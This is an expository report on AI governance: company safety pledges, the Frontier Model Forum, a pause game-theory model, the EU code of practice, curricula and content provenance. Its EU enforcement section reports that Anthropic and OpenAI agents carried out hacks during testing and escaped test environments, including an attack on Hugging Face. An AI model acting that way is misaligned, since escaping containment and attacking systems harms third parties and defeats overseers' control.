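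The public database is the most useful addition. Researchers could compare models from different companies without searching each company's reports, and see which companies had published nothing. Its value will depend on who decides that a result is too sensitive to publish. A company has good reason to keep instructions for a cyberattack private, but it might also want to hide an embarrassing test score.

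The Call covers more of what Amodei had asked for at the UN than the White House accord does, but fewer of the largest developers signed it. The table below uses the first list of signatories for each text.

| Company | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
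| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all three columns. The White House accord was an American initiative, so the absence of foreign companies is not surprising. Google and Meta had no such reason to stay out of the Paris Call. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective it can be without them. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, and the Call remained open to new signatories.

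Several companies that signed these texts had also signed the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. That code is linked to legal duties, unlike the joint promises.

### The Frontier Model Forum between summits

Summits last a day or two, so companies do more detailed work through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as writing safety frameworks and testing models for dangerous abilities. It has helped finance outside safety research through a fund of more than ten million dollars, and it supports the American standards project on frontier AI risks.

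In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in frontier models. If one company finds a way to bypass a model's safeguards, the others can check whether it also works on their own models. Because every member benefits, they have a reason to cooperate even without a penalty for refusing.

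The Forum is less suited to checking whether its members keep their promises, because they fund and govern it and it has no public power to punish them. It could help evaluators agree on common methods, but another body would have to decide whether a company had complied. Banks and hospitals outside the Forum would also miss warnings shared among members unless somebody passed them on.

### Two companies deciding whether to pause

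Sharing a vulnerability is easier than pausing because a company that pauses may lose ground to its competitors. In a simple example with invented payoffs, two companies each choose whether to pause or continue training a more capable model. If both pause, each gets 3. If both continue, each gets 2 because they share the risks of a race. If only one continues, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
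|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Company continues | 4 | 2 |
| Company continues and faces a penalty of 2 with probability *p* | 4 − 2*p* | 2 − 2*p* |

Without a penalty, a company always gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival continues. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both companies continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

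If a company that continues faces a penalty of 2 with probability *p*, its expected penalty is 2*p*, while its gain from continuing is still 1. Pausing is better when 2*p* is greater than 1, so when *p* is above one half, and the company is indifferent when *p* is exactly one half.

The probability *p* is the chance that a violation is both detected and punished. If an auditor notices 80 per cent of violations and a penalty follows in 60 per cent of those cases, *p* is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. At that level the company still continues, even though the auditor is quite good. If nobody imposes penalties, *p* is zero however many violations the auditor notices. The White House accord provides for auditors but not for penalties or a pause. Evaluators with an employee's access would probably improve detection, but somebody else would have to act on their findings.

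A larger penalty can make up for weaker detection. With a penalty of 4, for example, *p* only has to exceed one quarter. Auditors must also avoid false accusations. If *q* is the probability that they wrongly penalize a company that has paused, the original penalty of 2 works only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half. If auditors wrongly penalize a fifth of the companies that pause, *p* must therefore exceed 0.7.

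Auditors could help even without penalties if the companies faced the same choice many times. Each company could pause development for as long as the other did, and resume permanently after a violation. With these numbers, that threat is enough to deter a company that values the next round at least half as much as the present one, provided that each can see what its rival did, which an honest auditor could report. The threat fails if a company expects its first violation to give it a permanent lead, as some AGI developers might.

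The example also assumes that both companies know what each outcome is worth. If a company thought that continuing alone would give it 6 instead of 4, even a certain penalty of 2 would not stop it. If a race were so dangerous that both companies got 0 from continuing, each would want to pause when it expected the other to continue. Companies sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because releasing an unsafe model can harm their business.

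More companies would make an agreement harder to maintain. A third developer outside the auditors' reach could continue while the first two paused. The penalty might then leave those two worse off than if everyone had continued, giving them good reason to oppose it.

The example also leaves out governments, which could impose the penalty but might instead want their own companies to win. At the UN in September, Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and would "keep it that way", as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. A government with that aim might hesitate to punish a company for continuing, particularly if it could not verify that Chinese developers had paused.

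Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agree to slow down may be restricting the supply of a product. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the AI developers' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had argued that banning its members from competing on price protected public safety. Agreeing on how to test models is probably less risky than agreeing on when to train them, because each company remains free to decide what to build. The companies would face much less legal risk from a joint pause if a law required or expressly permitted it.

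## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers much of the same ground as the company leaders' joint pledges, but it is linked to a law, the AI Act. About a thousand people from companies, universities and civil society helped draft it, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must obey the Act whether or not they sign, and following the code is the simplest way to show that they do. The code has no separate category for AGI, but developers of the most advanced models must assess the risk of people losing control of them.

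### Why the AI Act called for a code

EU lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in their negotiations over the Act and described the duties only in outline. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they chose a code to fill in the detail because formal standards would have taken too long to write. Article 56 of the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, three months before the duties began. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. Companies therefore had less to gain from delay than they did with the standards for high-risk systems.

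Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

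The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few providers with the most advanced models. The copyright chapter contains five measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. One is to obey website owners' machine-readable instructions not to copy their content.

### How a thousand people took part

The European Commission's AI Office issued an open call for participants in July 2024 and held the first plenary meeting that September. It set up four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with developing the text. These experts chaired and vice-chaired the groups, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards.

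The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each one, and the chairs then decided what to change. The schedule was tight. The third draft came out on 11 March, and survey responses were due by 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). EU governments followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board, and public bodies from other parts of the world attended the plenary as observers.

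The chairs also held separate workshops where companies that develop general-purpose models could discuss the drafts directly with the people writing them. Other participants complained about these workshops.

The thousand participants could argue for changes but did not vote on the text, so no company or campaign group could block it. The chairs missed the May deadline but finished about ten months after the first plenary, whereas an ISO standard can take three years. By 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board had confirmed that the code was adequate.

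### The safety chapter and its list of risks

A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks, test its models and explain to the AI Office why it considers them safe enough to release. With some exceptions, it must also have independent outsiders evaluate the models. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines for this, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

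The developer must also decide who is responsible for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the whole arrangement works. These roles resemble the layers of control in the White House accord. The Commission published the guidance more than a year after the code because companies needed the roles explained more clearly.

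The chairs changed which risks developers must always assess. Their first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination stayed on this list in the second draft, but in the third the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could choose to consider.

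Technology companies had been asking for lighter duties. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, believes this pressure weakened the code. That may explain the change to the list, but there was also a legal argument for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably doesn't qualify because even a simple recruitment tool can discriminate. But this argument is incomplete, because the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights.

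Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to object to making the assessment of these risks optional. Civil society groups objected too, and the chairs partly reversed the change. Under the final code, every developer of an advanced model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

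Every draft included loss of control on the main list, although the wording changed. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is close to what the former Assembly presidents' AGI panel feared. Developers have to assess this risk whether or not anyone calls their model AGI.

### Who signed and who refused

Meta, Google and OpenAI were still studying the code a day after its publication, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. OpenAI and Google signed within weeks, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

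Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that the first list of signatories had 26 companies. By September 2026 there were 21, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Large companies such as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on both lists, but some small firms on the first, such as Virtuo Turing, were not on the later one.

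xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments a year earlier and later signed the White House accord, neither of which a court can enforce. This suggests that Meta objected partly to the code's legal consequences, as Kaplan's first reason implies.

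No Chinese developer was on the September 2026 list. This leaves a large gap in the code's coverage, although any Chinese company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU is still subject to the Act.

### What a company gains by signing

Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. This benefit applies only to the chapters a company has signed, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties.

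A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests comparing them with the code and explaining any gaps. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore still have to compare its measures with it. Meta can also expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. According to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), signatories will probably also face smaller fines.

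Signing does not protect a company that ignores the code. Nor does the code provide the formal presumption of compliance that comes with harmonised standards. Those standards are not due until August 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and until then the code is the closest available substitute for them. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then have to prove their compliance by other means.

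The AI Office treated new signatories leniently while they put the code's measures in place. It also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code, and it will review the text at least every two years.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and there are new tools for complaints and whistleblowing, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026)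 covered OpenAI's account of how its safety work matched the code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about safety, security and outside evaluations. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, regards the requests as the end of a very cooperative period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

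In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The missing report therefore does not by itself prove a violation.

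In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the code, about the hacks their agents carried out during testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes.

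The answer matters for AGI because, if the lawyers are right, a company could train and use a highly capable model internally while the Commission waited for it to reach the market. The official's interpretation would close part of that gap, but only after the model had escaped and affected someone in the EU. A third possibility is that the escapes showed a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research.

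In early December, people familiar with the matter mentioned that argument to Bloomberg and said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has not yet shown that it will fine a frontier developer or restrict its model.

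### The dispute over access

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and Germany's LobbyControl, complained that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with privileged access. Nemitz and Oueslati made a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) about the final weeks, when the Commission was hearing from a small number of leading US companies.

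The two groups also objected that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. They complained to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, saying the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

A coalition representing authors, performers, publishers and producers also criticised the final code in July 2025, saying that it and its accompanying documents failed to protect their work properly. Their main difficulty is that creators often cannot tell whether a company has used a particular book or song for training.

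Companies complained that the code required too much of them. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

Officials answer the charge of overreach by saying that the code helps companies meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. This is legally correct, since companies may comply in other ways. But in practice, a five-day deadline is more demanding than a duty to report without undue delay, and a company that rejects the deadline has to justify its alternative.

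The European Commission says the AI Office's supervision kept the process open and collaborative and gave the chairs the information they needed. This does not answer the complaint about separate workshops. A better defence is that lawmakers had already given companies a larger role in the Act, which lets the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process".

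The chairs also had practical reasons to consult developers. They needed to know how developers test their models, and a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been of little use. But the need for signatures gave companies leverage, because each could threaten to stay out. Meta opposed the code during drafting and refused to sign it anyway, so concessions did not guarantee support. Publishing minutes of the provider workshops, with the changes each company requested, would have let other participants respond and made it easier to judge who had influenced the text.

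### What a world forum would lack

A world forum could copy the code's independent chairs, successive drafts and written comments, but it would struggle to copy the law that made companies take them seriously. The European Parliament and the Council had already decided that developers must manage systemic risks, so participants argued about how to do it rather than whether to. At the UN, governments are still debating whether such duties should exist.

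The deadline was effective for a similar reason. The chairs finished two months late, but the duties were due to begin in August regardless, and the Commission could have written the rules itself if the chairs had failed. By contrast, no other body will impose common understandings if the UN Dialogue does not reach them in 2027.

Companies also want access to the EU's market of about 450 million people. A developer can withhold a model from Europe, but it would lose revenue and leave customers to its competitors. A world forum has no market, so its members would have to make compliance with the same text a condition of access to their own markets. The United States already objects to the European version, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

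## AI in university curricula and schools

Universities contribute to AI governance by training the people who build AI, and schools contribute by preparing everyone else to judge how companies and governments use and control it. Several international bodies have written model curricula and frameworks for this teaching. Unlike the European code of practice, they are not backed by law, so each university or education ministry decides whether to follow them. They cover AI in general, and the main curriculum for computer scientists includes almost nothing on AGI.

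### How three societies wrote CS2023

ACM published its first model curriculum for computer science degrees in 1968. It produced the latest edition, CS2023, with the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society invited AAAI to join them in 2020, and ACM later called AAAI's addition "essential and welcome". Eaton and Epstein, who represented AAAI in the drafting, write in *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum* that universities and colleges around the world use these guidelines.

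According to *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), ACM and the IEEE Computer Society each appointed a co-chair of the steering committee. The societies nominated six more members, and the other nine were educators who had volunteered and passed an interview. Each of the 17 members then recruited a group of specialists to revise one subject. In all, 94 people from 17 countries took part.

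In 2021, they surveyed 427 educators and 865 people in industry. They released drafts in May 2022, March 2023 and August 2023, and finished the text in January 2024. Ninety-nine outside reviewers commented on the drafts, and 182 educators answered surveys on which topics every graduate must know.

The AI chapter received less formal review than these totals suggest. The task force invited one outside reviewer for the first draft and got no review. It invited ten for the second draft and got two reviews. All eight members of the group that wrote the chapter worked in the United States, although people in Ireland and Switzerland also contributed.

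The drafters asked AAAI's whole membership for comments in October 2023. Some members thought the AI chapter neglected older techniques, while others found it archaic because it lacked the modern methods that employers want. There were also complaints that it paid too little attention to ethics. In response, the drafters added something for each side, including more hours on ethics and on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. Eaton and Epstein call the result "one-size-fits-none", but believe every university can teach it.

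### Why the societies could agree

The three societies had advantages that governments at the UN lack. Their members come largely from the same university departments, and ACM and the IEEE Computer Society had written curricula together since 1991, so nobody had to invent a procedure or argue about who should be in charge.

The drafters could also avoid many disputes by making topics optional. They divided the material into a core for all students, further topics for those who study a subject in depth, and electives. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that they kept the compulsory core to a minimum. A lecturer who failed to get a topic into the core could still teach it. Negotiators of a safety rule have less room for such compromise, because an optional limit on dangerous models would not restrain the companies that ignored it.

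CS2023 is not the only model curriculum, though no other text competed directly for the societies' endorsement. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Introduction to CS2023* (2024) mentions one from the All India Council for Technical Education and another, the "101 plan", from China's education ministry. The council and the ministry can influence universities in their own countries more directly than a foreign professional society can. The societies' agreement therefore does not mean that all computer science students worldwide will learn the same things about AI.

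### The hours for AI and ethics

CS2023 recommends at least 270 classroom hours for the compulsory core. The table shows how CS2023 divides some of them, with percentages calculated from the published hours.

| Subject | Core hours | Share of core |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 55 | 20.4% |
| Basic software development | 43 | 15.9% |
| Algorithms | 32 | 11.9% |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 18 | 6.7% |
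| Artificial intelligence | 12 | 4.4% |
| Security | 6 | 2.2% |

Eaton and Epstein give a higher figure of 16 hours for AI because they include four hours shared with algorithms and mathematics. The previous edition, from 2013, had no AI in its strictest category of compulsory material, but it put ten hours in a second category. Universities had to cover at least 80 per cent of the topics in that category, so many students would have learned some AI.

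Three of the 16 hours are for applications of AI and their effects on society. Students should examine a real application, learn the uses and weaknesses of tools such as ChatGPT, and get an overview of six social issues, one of which is human oversight and regulation. If a lecturer spent an hour on the overview and divided it equally among the six issues, oversight and regulation would get ten minutes.

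The drafters also wanted lecturers to teach ethics alongside technical subjects, so that students discuss bias, for instance, while they work with data. The separate 18 hours on society and ethics, up from 11 in 2013, cover privacy, professional codes and how to report software that may break the law. They also cover whether a product should be built at all, a question directly relevant to AGI. Only students who take the subject further study whistleblowing and the role of professional societies in public policy.

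Teaching this well may be difficult because, as the ethics chapter acknowledges, most computing lecturers are not moral philosophers. The chapter points out that lecturers often expect students to analyse an ethical problem without any training in ethics, although nobody expects them to write a mathematical proof before taking a course in mathematics.

In the United States, accreditation gives universities a stronger reason to cover the subject. The accrediting body ABET requires computer science degrees to cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society, according to *Do I Have to Take This Class?* (2025), a review of ethics requirements. But a university could meet this requirement without discussing advanced AI.

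### AGI and safety in the curriculum

The AI chapter of CS2023 does not mention AGI, and its listed topics do not include the problem of making an AI system's goals match its developers' intentions. The compulsory material covers the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and the test's flaws. This would be a natural place to compare definitions of AGI, but lecturers decide whether to do so.

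Students also learn to deal with badly specified problems, which is close to the main technical concern of IEEE's committee on AGI. A lecturer could use the committee's example of a system that takes control of its own reward. Without such an example, students may not realise that a badly specified problem could be dangerous as well as lead to poor results.

The most useful material for AGI governance in CS2023 is in the chapter on security. Students who study security in depth learn about repeatable tests of AI systems, verified training data and independent certification. One suggested aim is that they can "evaluate and predict emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears in a complex system although nobody designed it. The European code, the White House accord and the AGI panel's proposed certification system all depend on outside evaluators with skills like these. But this material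 is outside the compulsory core, so a university can follow CS2023 without teaching it.

This would matter less if developers learned about safety later. Many researchers at frontier companies have doctorates, so an undergraduate curriculum covers only part of their education. But a student who first learns about AI safety at work will learn it from a company with an interest in how its staff see the risks.

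### A ten-year cycle

Editions of the curriculum have appeared five to 13 years apart, and the drafters expected CS2023 to last about ten. Large language models came into wide use in the 18 months between the first draft and the final version, so the drafters had to add them to the core. They expected AI to keep changing quickly and asked lecturers to decide which advances to include.

A university that introduced a four-year degree based on CS2023 in autumn 2025 will not have graduates from it until 2029. The AGI panel thought in 2025 that AGI might arrive within five years. If it does, most of the people who build the first AGI systems will have finished their degrees under older curricula.

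The societies could act sooner, as they did in 2008, when they issued an interim revision of the 2001 curriculum. An interim revision limited to AI could add the testing of advanced models without revising the other 16 subjects. Anyone can comment on the online version of the curriculum, and ACM has agreed to consider a suggestion that the next edition include more core hours on AI. The societies would have to take those hours from another subject or make the core longer, which small colleges would find difficult.

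### Frameworks for schools

School frameworks reach far more people than university curricula and serve a different purpose. Most pupils will never train a model, but as adults they may have to decide whether to trust one, challenge a decision it makes about them, or vote for a politician who promises to regulate AI.

*AI Competency Framework for Students*, by Miao and Shiohira, covers four subjects (a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, its techniques and the design of AI systems) at three levels (understanding, applying and creating), for a total of 12 competencies. UNESCO published it in 2024 with another framework for teachers. The European Commission and the OECD released a draft of their own AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025.

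| Framework | Structure | A sample competency |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, for students | 12 competencies in four subjects at three levels | Understand a citizen's responsibilities in a society that uses AI |
| UNESCO, for teachers | 15 competencies in five subjects at three levels | Help to write ethical rules for using AI in education |
| Commission and OECD, 2025 draft | 22 competencies in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces |

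The sample competency from the Commission and OECD is about a pupil's own use of AI, and a teacher could easily practise it with a chatbot and a history question. UNESCO's competency on citizenship is closer to governance but harder to teach and test, because people disagree about what a citizen's responsibilities are.

Neither kind of lesson necessarily prepares someone to judge an institution. Suppose a company announces that an independent auditor has approved its latest model. A pupil who can spot a chatbot's mistakes may not know to ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor tested and what would have happened if the model had failed. Teachers could cover these questions in civics lessons without technical equipment, and the questions would still be useful if AGI arrived.

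UNESCO found that in 2022 only 15 countries had AI learning objectives in their national curricula, and seven had a framework or programme to train teachers in AI. These figures predate the frameworks, so they do not show how many countries have since adopted them. Even where a ministry adopts a framework, teachers need training and time, and other subjects compete for the same lessons.

### PISA 2029 and the AI Act's literacy duty

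The OECD can influence education ministries through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. Poor results have embarrassed governments into changing their schools. PISA 2029 will include an assessment of media and AI literacy, which gives ministries that expect their pupils to take it a reason to teach the subject, although they don't have to follow the OECD's framework.

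The test could also narrow what schools teach. Examiners can more easily mark whether a pupil has recognised an unreliable source than whether the pupil has a sensible view on who should control advanced AI. If teachers prepare pupils mainly for the test, they may leave out questions about governance that have no agreed answer.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. That November, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. The change would ease the burden on small firms, but employees could rely much less on encouragement than on an employer's duty to provide training. Even the original duty covered only people who work with AI, not tenants or job applicants whom an AI system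 assesses.

### Whether lessons change conduct

A course can improve what people know about AI without changing their attitudes or conduct. The surveys for CS2023 collected educators' and employers' views on what graduates should know, so they are evidence of professional opinion, not of what the teaching achieves. PISA will measure what pupils can do in a test, which is weak evidence of what they will do when a risky choice would save them time or money.

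McNamara's experiment with ACM's code of ethics found no detectable effect. It came closer to measuring conduct, but it did not test anything like 18 hours of teaching spread over a degree. A university department could run a better test by randomly assigning some classes to lessons on AI risk and later giving every student a project with a hidden safety flaw. It could compare how many students in each group reported the flaw when doing so would delay their work. This would measure what students do, although a university project lacks the pressure of a job.

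### Educators in governance forums

Educators controlled CS2023 because they wrote most of it. They have less influence in forums where governments and companies discuss AI. Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action* (2026) covers a session that February at which UNESCO announced an online course on AI ethics for developers, which it was developing with the research arm of the South Korean company LG. The course would teach developers to recognise common risks early, record their decisions and consider how a system affects different groups.

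The listed speakers came from UNESCO, the UN human rights office, Google, Microsoft, LG, an Indian software industry association, a law firm and a group that rates companies. They also included Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the UN Dialogue in Geneva that July. None represented a university, a school system or a teachers' organisation. The omission is striking because the main announcement was a course, though one session is weak evidence about forums in general.

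LG's involvement is useful because its staff know which decisions developers face, but it also means that an AI company is helping to decide what developers learn about their responsibilities. Courses alone cannot stop start-ups from putting governance aside while they build a product, hire a team and look for money, a tendency described by Ankit Bose of the Indian association.

Academics take part in many of the larger governance processes. They helped draft the European code, they sit on the UN's scientific panel, and universities can apply to attend the Dialogue. But organisers usually invite them for their research on AI or law. A professor who studies machine learning cannot say much about what a secondary school teacher with 30 pupils and no training in AI could realistically teach.

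Governments at the Geneva Dialogue put capacity-building first, and teachers will do much of that work. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could ask teachers' organisations and the drafters of CS2023 what they would need to train more evaluators and regulators. The answers would probably include money and staff, which governments would find harder to promise than another framework.

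## News media and standards for synthetic content

Most adults will learn about AGI from the news rather than in a classroom. News organisations also help govern AI, mainly by working on standards that let people check where a picture or recording came from. These standards concern AI-generated media in general, not AGI.

### How content provenance works

Content provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. According to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times led an effort in 2020 to attach this information to images. The effort grew into the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard.

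Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the image. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. It then stores the signed record in the image file as metadata.

When an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a second record that lists the crop, contains a hash of the new version and has its own signature. The camera's record stays in the file. The newspaper can add another signature when it publishes the picture.

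A reader's browser or app can then check the file by recalculating the hash, comparing it with the one in the latest record, and checking that each signature comes from a trusted signer. If everything matches, the reader can see who signed each version and what changes they recorded. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the hashes differ and the software can warn the reader. An image generator can use the same method to record that AI made a picture.

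### Where provenance fails

The simplest way to defeat the system is to remove the metadata. A screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata, and many websites delete metadata when they compress an upload. An invisible watermark in the image can help software find a copy of the lost metadata in a database, but editing can damage the watermark.

Someone who wants to deceive people can also choose an image generator that adds no credentials, and most older cameras and phones don't add them either. A picture without credentials could therefore be a fake or an ordinary photograph.

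A missing credential would be stronger evidence that a picture is fake if most genuine pictures had credentials. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 fakes, 10 of the fakes have valid credentials. If only 50 of the genuine photographs have credentials, 950 genuine photographs and 990 fakes lack them, so a photograph without credentials is about 51 per cent likely to be fake. If 950 of the genuine photographs have credentials, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. But a witness whose old phone can't attach credentials might then struggle to convince anyone that a real video was real.

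A valid signature can also mislead. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to sign a picture taken with another camera. Even a camera that works perfectly will sign a photograph of a staged scene. Provenance can show where a file came from, but a journalist still has to check whether the caption is accurate.

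### Partnership on AI's framework

Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has tried to get news organisations, platforms and AI companies to agree on how to handle synthetic media. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016. It now has more than 120 partner organisations, most of them from civil society. Company donations fund part of its work, and public-benefit groups pay no dues.

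The partnership launched its synthetic media framework in February 2023 as voluntary guidance for people who build the tools, create the media or distribute it. It covers consent, transparency, and the difference between responsible and harmful uses. Leibowicz lists the organisations that took part in the framework or an earlier deepfake detection project. They include three news organisations (the BBC, Canada's CBC and The New York Times), ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and TikTok, and six civil society and academic groups.

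The earlier project was a Facebook competition to find software that could recognise deepfakes, and the partnership oversaw its governance. In 2020, the winning entry correctly classified only about 65 per cent of the videos in a hidden test set. Deepfakes and detectors have both changed since then, but the result helps explain why so much later work went into labelling media at the source.

Participants in the framework wrote case studies about applying it, and the partnership published the first 11 in 2024. Contributors included broadcasters, AI companies, a dating app and a human rights group. The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people who wanted to remain anonymous in a documentary, whereas CBC News decided against using AI to hide a source's identity. Both choices were compatible with the framework, so an editor facing the same decision would still have to rely on the newsroom's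 own judgement.

Claire Leibowicz and Christian Cardona, who both worked for the partnership, analysed the 11 cases and emphasised consent, disclosing the use of AI and telling harmful uses from creative ones. The framework itself covers nearly the same themes. The cases illustrate how organisations can apply the framework, but they are weak evidence that it reduces deception, because the participants described their own conduct and nobody compared them with similar organisations outside the project.

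Leibowicz later interviewed 23 people about the governance of synthetic media. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part in the two projects: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers from North America and Europe, whom she included partly because they might be more critical of the partnership. She found that technical measures such as AI labels have limited value by themselves, and that success depends on the organisations involved trusting one another and on audiences trusting the labels.

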